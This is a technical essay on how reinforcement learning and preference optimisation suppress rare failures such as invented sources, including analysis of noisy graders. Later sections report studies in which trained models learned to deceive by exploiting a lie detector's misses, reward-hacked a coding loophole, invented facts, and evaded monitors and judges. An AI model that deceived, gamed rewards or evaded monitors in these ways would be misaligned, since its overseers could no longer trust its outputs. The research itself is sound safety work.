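An assistant has a probability for every sequence of tokens it could write, and a great many of those sequences contain an invented source. With 1,000 surnames, 500 journals and 50 years to choose from, there are 25 million possible references even if the title stays the same. The single-label premise requires one score for "invents a source", like the bank's score for "fraud", but an assistant has no such score.

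For a prompt $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of outputs that the grader would label as failures. The failure rate is the total probability of this set:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \in F(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list the members of $F(x)$. The trainer can only use the grader to check whether a given output belongs, so a grader that makes mistakes defines a slightly different set.

### Subgroups and unseen classes

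A classifier's rare class can also be varied. Most of the bank's frauds may involve stolen cards and only a few forged invoices, and a model may learn to catch the stolen cards but miss the invoices. This is called within-class imbalance, and small groups within a class that need their own rule are called small disjuncts. But stolen cards and forged invoices are different inputs with the same correct output, so an engineer who raises the fraud score raises it for both, and for schemes nobody has thought of yet. The assistant's variety is in its outputs, and an engineer can't raise or lower the probability of all of them by adjusting a single number.

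A classifier may also receive inputs from a class that was missing from its training data. If the bank starts to process test payments, which are neither honest nor fraudulent, its classifier has no score for that class. But the policy already gives some probability to an invented article that never came up in training, and the grader would label it a failure like any other.

### Outputs with nothing in common

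A small model shows how much the size of the set could matter. Suppose $K$ failures share the probability $p$ equally, and $M$ acceptable outputs share the rest. Each output has its own logit, so training on one does not directly change the others. With rewards of 1 and 0 the average reward is $1-p$, which gives an acceptable output an advantage of $p$ and a failure an advantage of $-(1-p)$. The exact policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage:

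$$\frac{dz_{\text{fail}}}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p}{K}\,(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz_{\text{ok}}}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-p}{M}\,p$$

The difference between these rates is the rate at which the log-odds of failure change. Multiplying it by $p(1-p)$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

This calculation is derived here, not taken from the papers discussed below. With one output of each kind, the last bracket is 2. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is 0.001001, so training is about 2,000 times slower. Cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% then takes $\eta t$ of about 9 million instead of 4,500. Yet both policies start with one failure in 1,000 answers, so their imbalance ratios are the same.

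The number of acceptable outputs also matters. If there is only one, such as a fixed sentence declining to name a source, the bracket is at least 1 however large $K$ is. Making that one sentence more likely then suppresses all the failures together, which may be why a stock reply is easy to train.

When failures are not equally likely, $K$ becomes an effective number, equal to 1 divided by the chance that two randomly drawn failures are identical. Common failures also decline much faster than rare ones. Suppose the assistant produces one common invention in 0.09% of answers and each of 100 rare ones in 0.0001%. If there are very many acceptable answers, an $\eta t$ of 10,000 reduces the common invention by 90% and each rare one by only about 1%. The overall failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.019%, and the rare inventions now make up more than half of it. Much the same happens with the bank's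 forged invoices, so the warning about neglected subgroups does carry over.

Training does suppress behaviours in practice, so real outputs must be more closely related than they are in this model. If they were unrelated, a real assistant would have an enormous effective $K$, since two long answers are hardly ever identical, and training would achieve nothing.

### How training on one output changes another

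Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a policy in which outputs share parameters. Each output $y$ has a list of features $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of these with the parameters, $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$. Under exact gradient training with a learning rate of 1, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

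where $A$ is the advantage. The first term is the effect of an output on itself. The sum adds the effect of every other output, in proportion to how much its features overlap with those of $y$. If features have length 1 and do not overlap, the sum vanishes and each output has its own logit, as in the model above. If two invented references have an overlap of 0.5, penalising one also lowers the logit of the other by half as much, even if the policy has never written the other.

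The same setting gives a simple learning curve for the whole set of failures (again derived here):

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\big\|\bar\phi_{\text{fail}}-\bar\phi_{\text{ok}}\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar\phi_{\text{fail}}$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{ok}}$ are the average features of failures and of acceptable outputs, weighted by their current probabilities. Training speed depends on the distance between these averages. For unrelated outputs, the squared distance is exactly $1/K + 1/M$. The table shows the effect of some overlap when $K$ is 1,000 and $M$ is 1 million.

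| Overlap among failures | Overlap among acceptable outputs | Overlap between the two kinds | Squared distance | $\eta t$ from 0.1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 9.0 million |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 89,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.201 | 45,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.021 | 430,000 |

An overlap of 0.1 among the failures makes training about 100 times faster. At that overlap, the result would be nearly the same for a million failures as for 1,000. The last row shows the drawback of overlap between failures and acceptable outputs. An invented article may have features very similar to those of a real but obscure one, in which case penalising the invented article also makes the real one less likely.

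Every row has the same failure rate and the same ratio of failures to acceptable answers. The rows differ in how well training generalises from one output to another, which an imbalance ratio does not measure. Training may well generalise worse for a broad behaviour, such as the harmful answers without a common trigger in the PEARL tests, than for a narrow one.

A classifier depends on generalisation too. Training on one fraud changes the score of another through their shared features, and a new scheme that resembles none of the old ones may go undetected. But the bank's engineer can lower the threshold for flagging a payment, which catches more frauds of every kind but also raises more false alarms. The assistant has no equivalent threshold that its developers could adjust to reduce invented sources.

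Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this kind of generalisation in a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair of answers, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data. After a step on a whole set of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely, and they attributed this partly to interference between related answers.

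### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever a failure loses, other outputs gain. Suppose that when the assistant makes a certain claim, it gives no source 60% of the time, a real source 39.9% of the time and an invented one 0.1% of the time. The grader accepts the claim with a real source or with none, and each of the three options has its own logit. Penalising an output lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other logit by that output's own probability. One penalty of step size 1 on the invented source therefore has this effect:

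| Option | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.0% | +0.600 | 64.8% |
| Real source | 39.9% | +0.399 | 35.2% |
| Invented source | 0.1% | −0.999 | 0.02% |

Although the real source was not penalised, it loses about 60 times as much probability as the invented one. The most likely option gains probability from both.

Ren and Sutherland described this in a 2024 paper on how fine-tuning changes language models. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren calls it the squeezing effect and attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When an update penalises one of these outputs, most of the probability that output loses goes to the others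 in the group.

The squeezing goes further when the trainer uses stored failures instead of fresh samples. The trainer penalises a stored failure in every pass through the data, however improbable it has become. In the three-option model, 100 penalties of size 0.1 would leave the assistant naming a real source in fewer than 1 of 3,000 answers. On-policy training with the same step size would need hundreds of billions of sampled answers to reach that point, because it penalises only the failures that the model samples, and these keep getting rarer.

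On-policy training does not fully avoid this effect. With exact gradients, when the rate of invented sources has fallen tenfold, the share of answers with no source has risen from 60% to 70%. After a hundredfold cut it is 83%, and only 17% of answers name a real source. A KL penalty works against this shift, because the optimum of the penalised objective keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs the same as in the reference model. The trainer could also reward answers with a real source more than answers with no source.

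A longer answer involves many such choices, and the mix of good and bad options can differ at each one. Once the assistant has begun a reference to an article it does not know, nearly every name it could write next leads to an invented source. Penalising one name at that point mostly makes other false names more likely. To reduce the failure rate, the update also has to make the assistant less likely to start the reference, or make the other false names less likely through features they share with the penalised one.

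### Experiments with fixed preference data

The clearest experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of answers, usually collected beforehand, in which one answer is preferred and the other rejected. It widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The objective doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely, because the gap also widens if both log-probabilities fall and the rejected answer's falls further.

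In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers during training. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained the larger Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

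The effect can undo the purpose of training. The same researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace this to pairs in which the two answers are too similar. Their measure of similarity is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. The inner product plays the same part here as the overlap of features in Shang and colleagues' equation. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals. It worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly imitates the preferred answers.

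In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained another small model, Pythia-410M, on a public data set of human preferences and measured both displacement and squeezing. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.4. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9, while that of the rest of the distribution fell by 24.8. They found a similar shift in multi-class logistic regression when they penalised a class that was already improbable. Squeezing is therefore a property of softmax and can also occur in a classifier. The bank's classifier is safe from it because each of its examples has a correct label, so every step that lowers a wrong label's probability raises the right one's.

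Their remedy is to weaken the push on a rejected answer once it has become improbable. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a gate

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s-0.1)}}$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and the answer gets nearly the full penalty, while at $s = 0.02$ it gets about 2% of it. This is the opposite of inverse-frequency reweighting. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* gives a similar diagnosis for models that handle both images and text: *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model already considers unlikely.

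With the gate, the log-probability of preferred answers rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9 as it did under plain DPO. For unrelated answers, it fell by 1.4 instead of 27.6. The drawback was a smaller gap between preferred and rejected answers, 8.5 instead of 14.5. Training still suppressed rejected answers, lowering their log-probability by about 7.3, which makes a typical one some 1,500 times less likely. The benefit to preferred answers held across four models and two data sets.

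However, the gate might do little in on-policy training. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a total probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, but $s$ is 0.8 and the gate stays open. Answers just sampled from the policy tend to consist of high-probability tokens, so one improbable token that begins an invented source would hardly change the mean.

### Experiments with on-policy training

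Penalties on wrong answers can also hold down the probability of correct ones, even when the answers are freshly sampled. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled eight answers, made one GRPO update from the original model, and measured how much the likelihood of the correct answers changed. Some became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. Without the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger.

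The effect was strongest where the wrong answers were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer followed the correct method but dropped 29 at the last step. The update penalised the whole text, including words such as "odd" and "prime" that a correct answer also needs. An assistant's answer with one invented reference after three good paragraphs is a similar case.

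Dropping the penalties over a full training run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues got 41.9% by reducing the penalty only on tokens whose internal representations closely matched those of correct answers. The same method raised accuracy from 33.9% to 36.3% for a model with 3 billion parameters. The gains are modest, but they suggest that a trainer should aim the penalty at the tokens that make an answer a failure. This may be easier for invented sources than for mathematics, because a catalogue check identifies which reference is invented.

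Penalising invented references can do more harm to real ones when the inventions are rare. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses models that use a search tool and proves that a penalised answer does more harm to correct ones when the policy gave it a low probability, and when its representations resemble theirs. Rare inventions that resemble real references would meet both conditions, so giving them extra weight would increase the harm to real references. *ResRL* raises this concern about methods that put more weight on failures, and proposes separating what failures share with good answers from what is unique to them before applying the penalty.

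Other results are more favourable to penalties. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) penalised models for wrong answers to mathematics problems and gave no reward for right ones. Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, against 93.9% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept nearly all the variety of the original model's outputs, whereas training only on right answers quickly reduced it. The researchers explain that a penalty moves probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, and many of those were correct in these tests.

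*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probabilities of the most likely tokens during training and found that penalties alone slowed the concentration on the top candidate but did not stop it. The two findings are consistent if the effect of a penalty depends on which token receives it. In the three-option model, a penalty of step size 0.5 on the option with 60% leaves it and the real source at about 50% each, while the same penalty on the option with 0.1% raises the probability of the leading option. *SPS* (2026) also describes this effect of penalising unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning, where the penalty barely changes the probability of the token itself. A model that often gets mathematics wrong will often have a wrong token as its most likely choice. An assistant that invents a source once in 1,000 answers nearly always departs from its most likely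 choice to do so, so penalties would mostly fall on unlikely tokens, where they work less well.

Peng and colleagues therefore strengthen the penalty only when the wrong token is the top candidate. They also spread the reward for a right token over several likely candidates. In a toy problem with six correct sequences of actions, the model trained with GRPO produced only one of them by the end, while the one trained with their method kept all six and made no mistakes. Adding a bonus for randomness also kept all six but reduced accuracy to 48%. The stronger penalty would rarely apply to the assistant, since an invented source is seldom the top candidate, but spreading the reward might help keep real references in use.

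When acceptable answers earn different rewards, a model may come to favour a mediocre one, as Mei and colleagues' three-action policy did for a time. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success led it to learn both. In other cases, partial rewards worked and full-success rewards did not. An assistant that gets most of the reward for an answer without sources could similarly stop citing them, provided that this reward is above its current average reward.

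These on-policy tests measured reasoning or instruction-following, and in most of them failures were common. A more direct test would penalise the assistant for inventing sources only in medical answers, then count the invented sources in its legal answers. If 0.1% of legal answers contained an invented source before training, a sample of 100,000 would include about 100 such answers, enough to tell whether training had halved the rate. Counting the real sources in the same answers would show whether they had also declined.

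## Labels from a grader that makes mistakes

When failures are rare, a grader that mislabels few acceptable answers can still flag more acceptable answers than failures. Its verdicts may therefore be less dependable than the bank's fraud records, contrary to the label premise.

Suppose the assistant's grader misses 10% of invented sources and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100,000 answers contain 100 failures. The grader catches 90 of them but also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates.

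| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The bank would have the same trouble if its fraud records came from a grader like this, but the share of flags that were correct would stay at 8% however well the classifier learned. The bank could also pay someone to recheck the 1,089 flagged payments once, then use the corrected records for years. The assistant produces new answers each round, and as training makes failures rarer, a smaller share of the flags is correct. Finding one real failure among the flagged answers takes about 12 checks at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 112 at 0.01%.

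### Random errors

Training might seem bound to fail if 92% of its penalties are mistakes. If the mistakes are random, though, it still works. Let $\mu$ be the share of failures that the grader misses and $a$ the share of acceptable answers that it flags. An acceptable answer then earns an average reward of $1-a$ and a failure earns $\mu$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \mu - a$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.89 for the assistant's grader, so the average REINFORCE update is 0.89 times as large as it would be without grading errors, and training takes about 12% longer.

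In the one-logit model, the 999 false alarms do little harm. A caught failure lowers the failure logit by nearly the full step $\eta$. At $p = 0.001$, a false alarm raises it by about a thousandth of that, because the log-probability of a nearly certain option hardly changes with the logit. Together the false alarms undo about one of the 90 catches, and the small rewards for the other acceptable answers offset that. If acceptable answers have separate logits, a false alarm can lower one of them a lot, but random errors affect all of them at the same rate.

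False alarms do add noise, however. With groups of 16, about 15% contain a false alarm and only 1.4% contain a caught failure, so most of the groups that produce an update penalise a randomly chosen good answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the learning curve for GRPO with such a grader. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "false positive" is a missed failure and their "false negative" is a false alarm. In the notation used here, the curve is

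$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = 1 - a - Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the grader accepts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the direction of training depends only on the sign of $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. If $J$ is positive, the failure rate falls towards zero. If it is zero, the grader accepts failures as often as acceptable answers and the policy drifts. If it is negative, training makes failures more common until they take over.

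The speed depends on which kind of error the grader makes. Without false alarms, group standardisation still gives rare failures their extra weight, and the failure rate falls as

$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J\,t^2}$$

which differs from the noise-free tail only by the factor $1/J$. With any false alarms at all, the rewards keep varying even when there are no failures left. The standard deviation cannot fall below about $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, the extra weight on failures stops growing, and the tail becomes

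$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{\eta J\,t}$$

The next table applies the curve to four graders, assuming very large groups.

| Grader | $\eta t$ from 1% to 0.01% | $\eta t$ from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 180 | 1,800 |
| Misses half of all failures | 250 | 2,500 |
| Flags 1% of acceptable answers | 1,020 | 99,500 |
| Misses 10% and flags 1% | 1,130 | 111,000 |

In the second stage, training takes about 40% longer with a grader that misses half of all failures, and 55 times as long with one that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. Rad and colleagues suggest that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, which is right for the plain policy gradient but not for these tails. Here the grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, with no other errors, slows training the most even though its $J$ is 0.99.

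False alarms matter less in groups of ordinary size. A false-alarm rate of 1% limits the weight of a failure to about 9, but a group of 16 answers already limits it to 3.9. With groups of 16, the assistant's grader lengthens training by only about a sixth. A trainer who used groups of several hundred answers to give rare failures more weight would lose most of the benefit to false alarms.

With a KL penalty, random errors also change the final failure rate. Rad and colleagues show that this rate is below the reference model's if $J$ is positive, equal to it if $J$ is zero, and above it if $J$ is negative. For the plain reward, the odds of failure fall by a factor of $e^{Jc/\beta}$, compared with $e^{c/\beta}$ without errors. With $c/\beta = 5$, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.007% without errors, to about 0.012% with the assistant's grader, and to 0.08% if $J$ is 0.5.

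### A test with Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. A set of tests decided whether each program was right, and the researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. These are its results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs:

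| $J$ | Missed failures | False alarms | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear, and even a slightly negative $J$ ruined the model. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues make no claim about that.

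They say that the difference between the two graders with $J = 0.3$ supports their two tails. But the tails predict that false alarms do more harm, and here missed failures did more harm because this model failed on 87% of the problems. At that failure rate, the standard deviation in the full equation is 0.19 with 70% false alarms and 0.44 with 70% missed failures, so the run with false alarms should be more than twice as fast. The result fits the equation for common failures but doesn't test the prediction for rare ones.

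### Errors that repeat

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Earlier studies had trained models on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys and reported results close to those with correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such data set and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. They removed the problems with right keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with clean data, and no better than when training rewarded any answer in the required format. When only some of the keys were wrong, the smallest loss was 1.5 points, with 10% of the keys wrong.

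Real mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

The two studies differ in the kind of noise. Rad and colleagues flipped each verdict independently, so a correct program that lost its reward once would probably earn it the next time. A grader with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. It rejects every correct answer to that question, so $a$ is 1 and $J$ can't be above zero. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, $J$ is $1 - 0.3 - 1 = -0.3$.

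The learning curve applies to each prompt separately, so even when the average $J$ is positive, more training makes the model worse on prompts where $J$ is negative. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong keys were mistakes that the same base model had made. The model earned 149% more reward from them than from correct keys, because it only had to repeat what it already tended to write.

A grader that relies on a catalogue repeats its mistakes too, rejecting the same unlisted article or accepting the same fictitious entry every time.

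### Wrong labels that the policy can reach

A mislabelled payment affects the bank's classifier in every pass through the data, but the effect of a wrong answer key on a policy depends on whether the policy ever writes the answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the policy can produce a matching output and "inactive" if it cannot. If the label is inactive, the grader rejects every answer in the group, so all the advantages are zero and the only effect is that the prompt is wasted. If the label is active, the grader rewards the policy for wrong answers that match it.

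In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems with some of the correct answer keys replaced. The replacements were either unreachable (strings the model was very unlikely to write) or reachable (wrong answers it had just written). Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Wrong keys | Average with unreachable keys | Average with reachable keys |
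|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the keys were unreachable, the model still gained more than 11 points from the few correct ones, but when 90% were reachable, it ended up worse than it started. At 50%, the type of key made little difference on mathematics, but on three benchmarks in other subjects the model averaged 57.2% with unreachable keys and 49.1% with reachable ones.

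By the strict definition, a label is unreachable only if the policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax policy never does. In practice, a label is reachable if a matching output turns up among the samples. The assistant's grader might accept many invented articles that the assistant has never cited, but these mistakes have no effect on training until one of those articles appears in a batch. Training can also make an output more likely, so a grader error that has no effect now may have one later.

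### Failures that the grader always misses

A grader can miss 10% of invented sources in very different ways. Suppose a tenth of the invented sources are conference papers and the rest are journal articles. One grader has a 10% chance of missing each invented source. Another catches every invented journal article but accepts every invented conference paper. Both wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers, and both have a $J$ of 0.89 at the start of training.

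If the grader misses failures at random, the failure rate falls towards zero. The other grader has a $J$ of 0.99 for journal articles but $1 - 1 - 0.01 = -0.01$ for conference papers, because it always gives an invented conference paper the full reward and denies it to 1% of acceptable answers. Training removes the invented articles and leaves the invented conference papers, so the share of failures that the grader misses rises from 10% towards 100%. A miss rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence of how the grader will perform later.

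The invented papers also become more common, though slowly at first. In the one-logit model with the plain reward, they need $\eta t$ of about 990,000 to go from 0.01% of answers to 1%, but then only about 10,800 to go from 1% to 50%. If the grader raised no false alarms, the papers would earn the same as acceptable answers and gain almost nothing. If it gave extra credit for citing sources, they could grow much faster. (Penalties on invented articles may also suppress the papers through shared features, which this model leaves out.)

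Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable outputs matter little for a limited time. Suppose the grader's rewards are wrong only for a set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$, and by at most $\Delta$. One policy trains on these rewards and another on the correct ones, both from the same starting point. Up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two policies give to any event differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

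$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})$ is the initial probability of the set and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The result does not rely on the outputs being absent from the samples, because an improbable output contributes little even to an exact softmax gradient.

Shang and colleagues call such errors benign, but the allowed probability shrinks very fast as $T$ grows. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound guarantees that errors on outputs with a total probability of 0.01% are harmless only up to a $T$ of about 0.5. At $T = 2$, the initial probability must be below 4 in 100 billion for the guarantee to hold. The bound is extremely conservative compared with the 990,000 in the one-logit model, but it gives no assurance about a long training run.

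They also prove that an error usually does little harm if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average. If the average is 0.99 and the grader gives an answer with an invented source a reward of 0.3 instead of 0, the update still makes that answer less likely. Errors are dangerous when they raise a failure's reward above the average.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a policy can be rewarded for failures that a grader misses. They built a data set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that the preceding text contradicts. They trained a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector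 caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. These scores imitate a hurried labeller who prefers the deceptive answer unless warned about it.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels, either with GRPO and a learned reward model or with DPO on the fixed pairs. Under GRPO, how often the trained policy deceived depended sharply on the detection rate, the share of lies that the detector caught. The policy's answers were deceptive 8% of the time when the detection rate was 95%, and 93% of the time when it was 57%. The change came at a rate of about 70%, below which most answers were deceptive.

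Random misses would not have produced a threshold that high. If the detector catches each lie with probability $D$, a lie earns $2(1-D) - D = 2 - 3D$ on average. A truthful answer earns 1, so lying earns more only if $D$ is below one third. At a detection rate of 0.6, an average lie would earn 0.2. The policies became deceptive anyway, so they must have moved towards lies that the detector was more likely than average to miss.

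DPO policies were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and their deception increased gradually as the detector got worse. They learned from the same labelled pairs as the GRPO policies, but their own answers were never scored during training, which makes them more like the bank's classifier. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two to DPO's lack of exploration.

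A stronger KL penalty (larger $\beta$) also reduced undetected lying, because it kept the model close to the starting model, which was already honest. At a detection rate of about 70%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the share fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing $\beta$ had much less effect.

An assistant that invents sources in 1 of 1,000 answers has a weaker incentive to invent them, because when the grader misses an invented source, the answer normally earns the same reward as a good one, not twice as much. The incentive would be stronger if the grader also rewarded answers for being well referenced.

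### Penalties from a monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in groups of 16, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. In a programming task, a loophole let the model collect the full reward without solving the problem. They imposed a penalty whenever a monitor flagged a response as using the loophole. The monitor was either another language model or a probe, a small classifier applied to activations. For comparison, they also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

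With the realistic monitors, most runs still ended with a model that exploited the loophole. Simulated monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate did as well as or better than realistic ones of equal or higher accuracy. The researchers estimate that, with a 90% accurate monitor whose errors are random, exploiting the loophole earns 0.8 on average and attempting the problem honestly earns about 1.25. The model cannot improve on the 0.8 because the errors have no pattern to learn.

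A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Four language models used as judges scored about the same on labelled examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. One judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs against it. Three judges not used in that training lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so different judges' errors can overlap considerably.

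Heavier penalties made the loophole less rewarding but also gave the policy more to gain from the monitor's mistakes. In one setup with a probe and a double-weight penalty, 40% of runs ended up returning only incorrect programs. A larger weight on failures can therefore backfire when the labels have systematic errors, even though in the one-logit model it would only speed up training.

Another of their tasks is closer to the running example. The model wrote short biographies of famous people and was rewarded for the number of facts, the share that were true, and the general quality. It learned to invent facts, because the extra detail raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A basic monitor, whether a judge or a probe, did not prevent this. The probe caught 68% of the failures in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged while the policy was learning.

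A more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier prompts together eliminated the problem, with the judge and the threshold making most of the difference. A lower threshold accepts more false alarms, which is the opposite of what the GRPO tail recommends for random errors. But invented facts were common and well rewarded here, so missing them did more harm than flagging some good biographies. Similar changes to the probe reduced the share of biographies with this fault by only 9 percentage points.

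### Good answers that the grader always flags

False alarms can be systematic too. Suppose the grader's catalogue leaves out small journals, and 1% of the assistant's answers cite real articles from them. If these are the only false alarms, the overall rate is still 1%, but all the mistaken penalties fall on the same kind of answer. Training then penalises citing a small journal as a failure, and answers that do this are ten times as common as answers that invent a source.

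The citations of real articles from small journals therefore disappear first. If each kind of answer has its own logit and there are very many other acceptable answers, cutting invented sources from 0.1% to 0.01% takes $\eta t$ of about 9,000. Over the same period, the real articles from small journals fall from 1% to about 0.011%, so the assistant loses nearly all of these real citations while removing nine tenths of the invented ones.

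Meanwhile, the grader's false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to about 0.011%, because the assistant would no longer write the answers that set off false alarms. A trainer who counted flags would see both problems going away and could discover the loss only by counting real citations separately. The KL penalty gives small-journal citations no special protection, because it lowers their odds by the same factor as those of inventions.

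Some false alarms do no harm. Shang and colleagues show that a low reward for a mediocre output can speed up learning if it stops the policy from settling on that output. If the grader flagged some answers for citing no sources, this might keep the assistant from leaving out references.

### Noise corrections from classification

Research on classifiers has produced several ways of dealing with wrong labels. One is to estimate the error rates and correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt two versions of this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $r$ with

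$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mu}{1 - \mu - a}$$

For the assistant's grader, an accepted answer gets a score of 1.011 and a flagged one gets −0.112. Averaged over the grader's errors, acceptable answers score exactly 1 and failures 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

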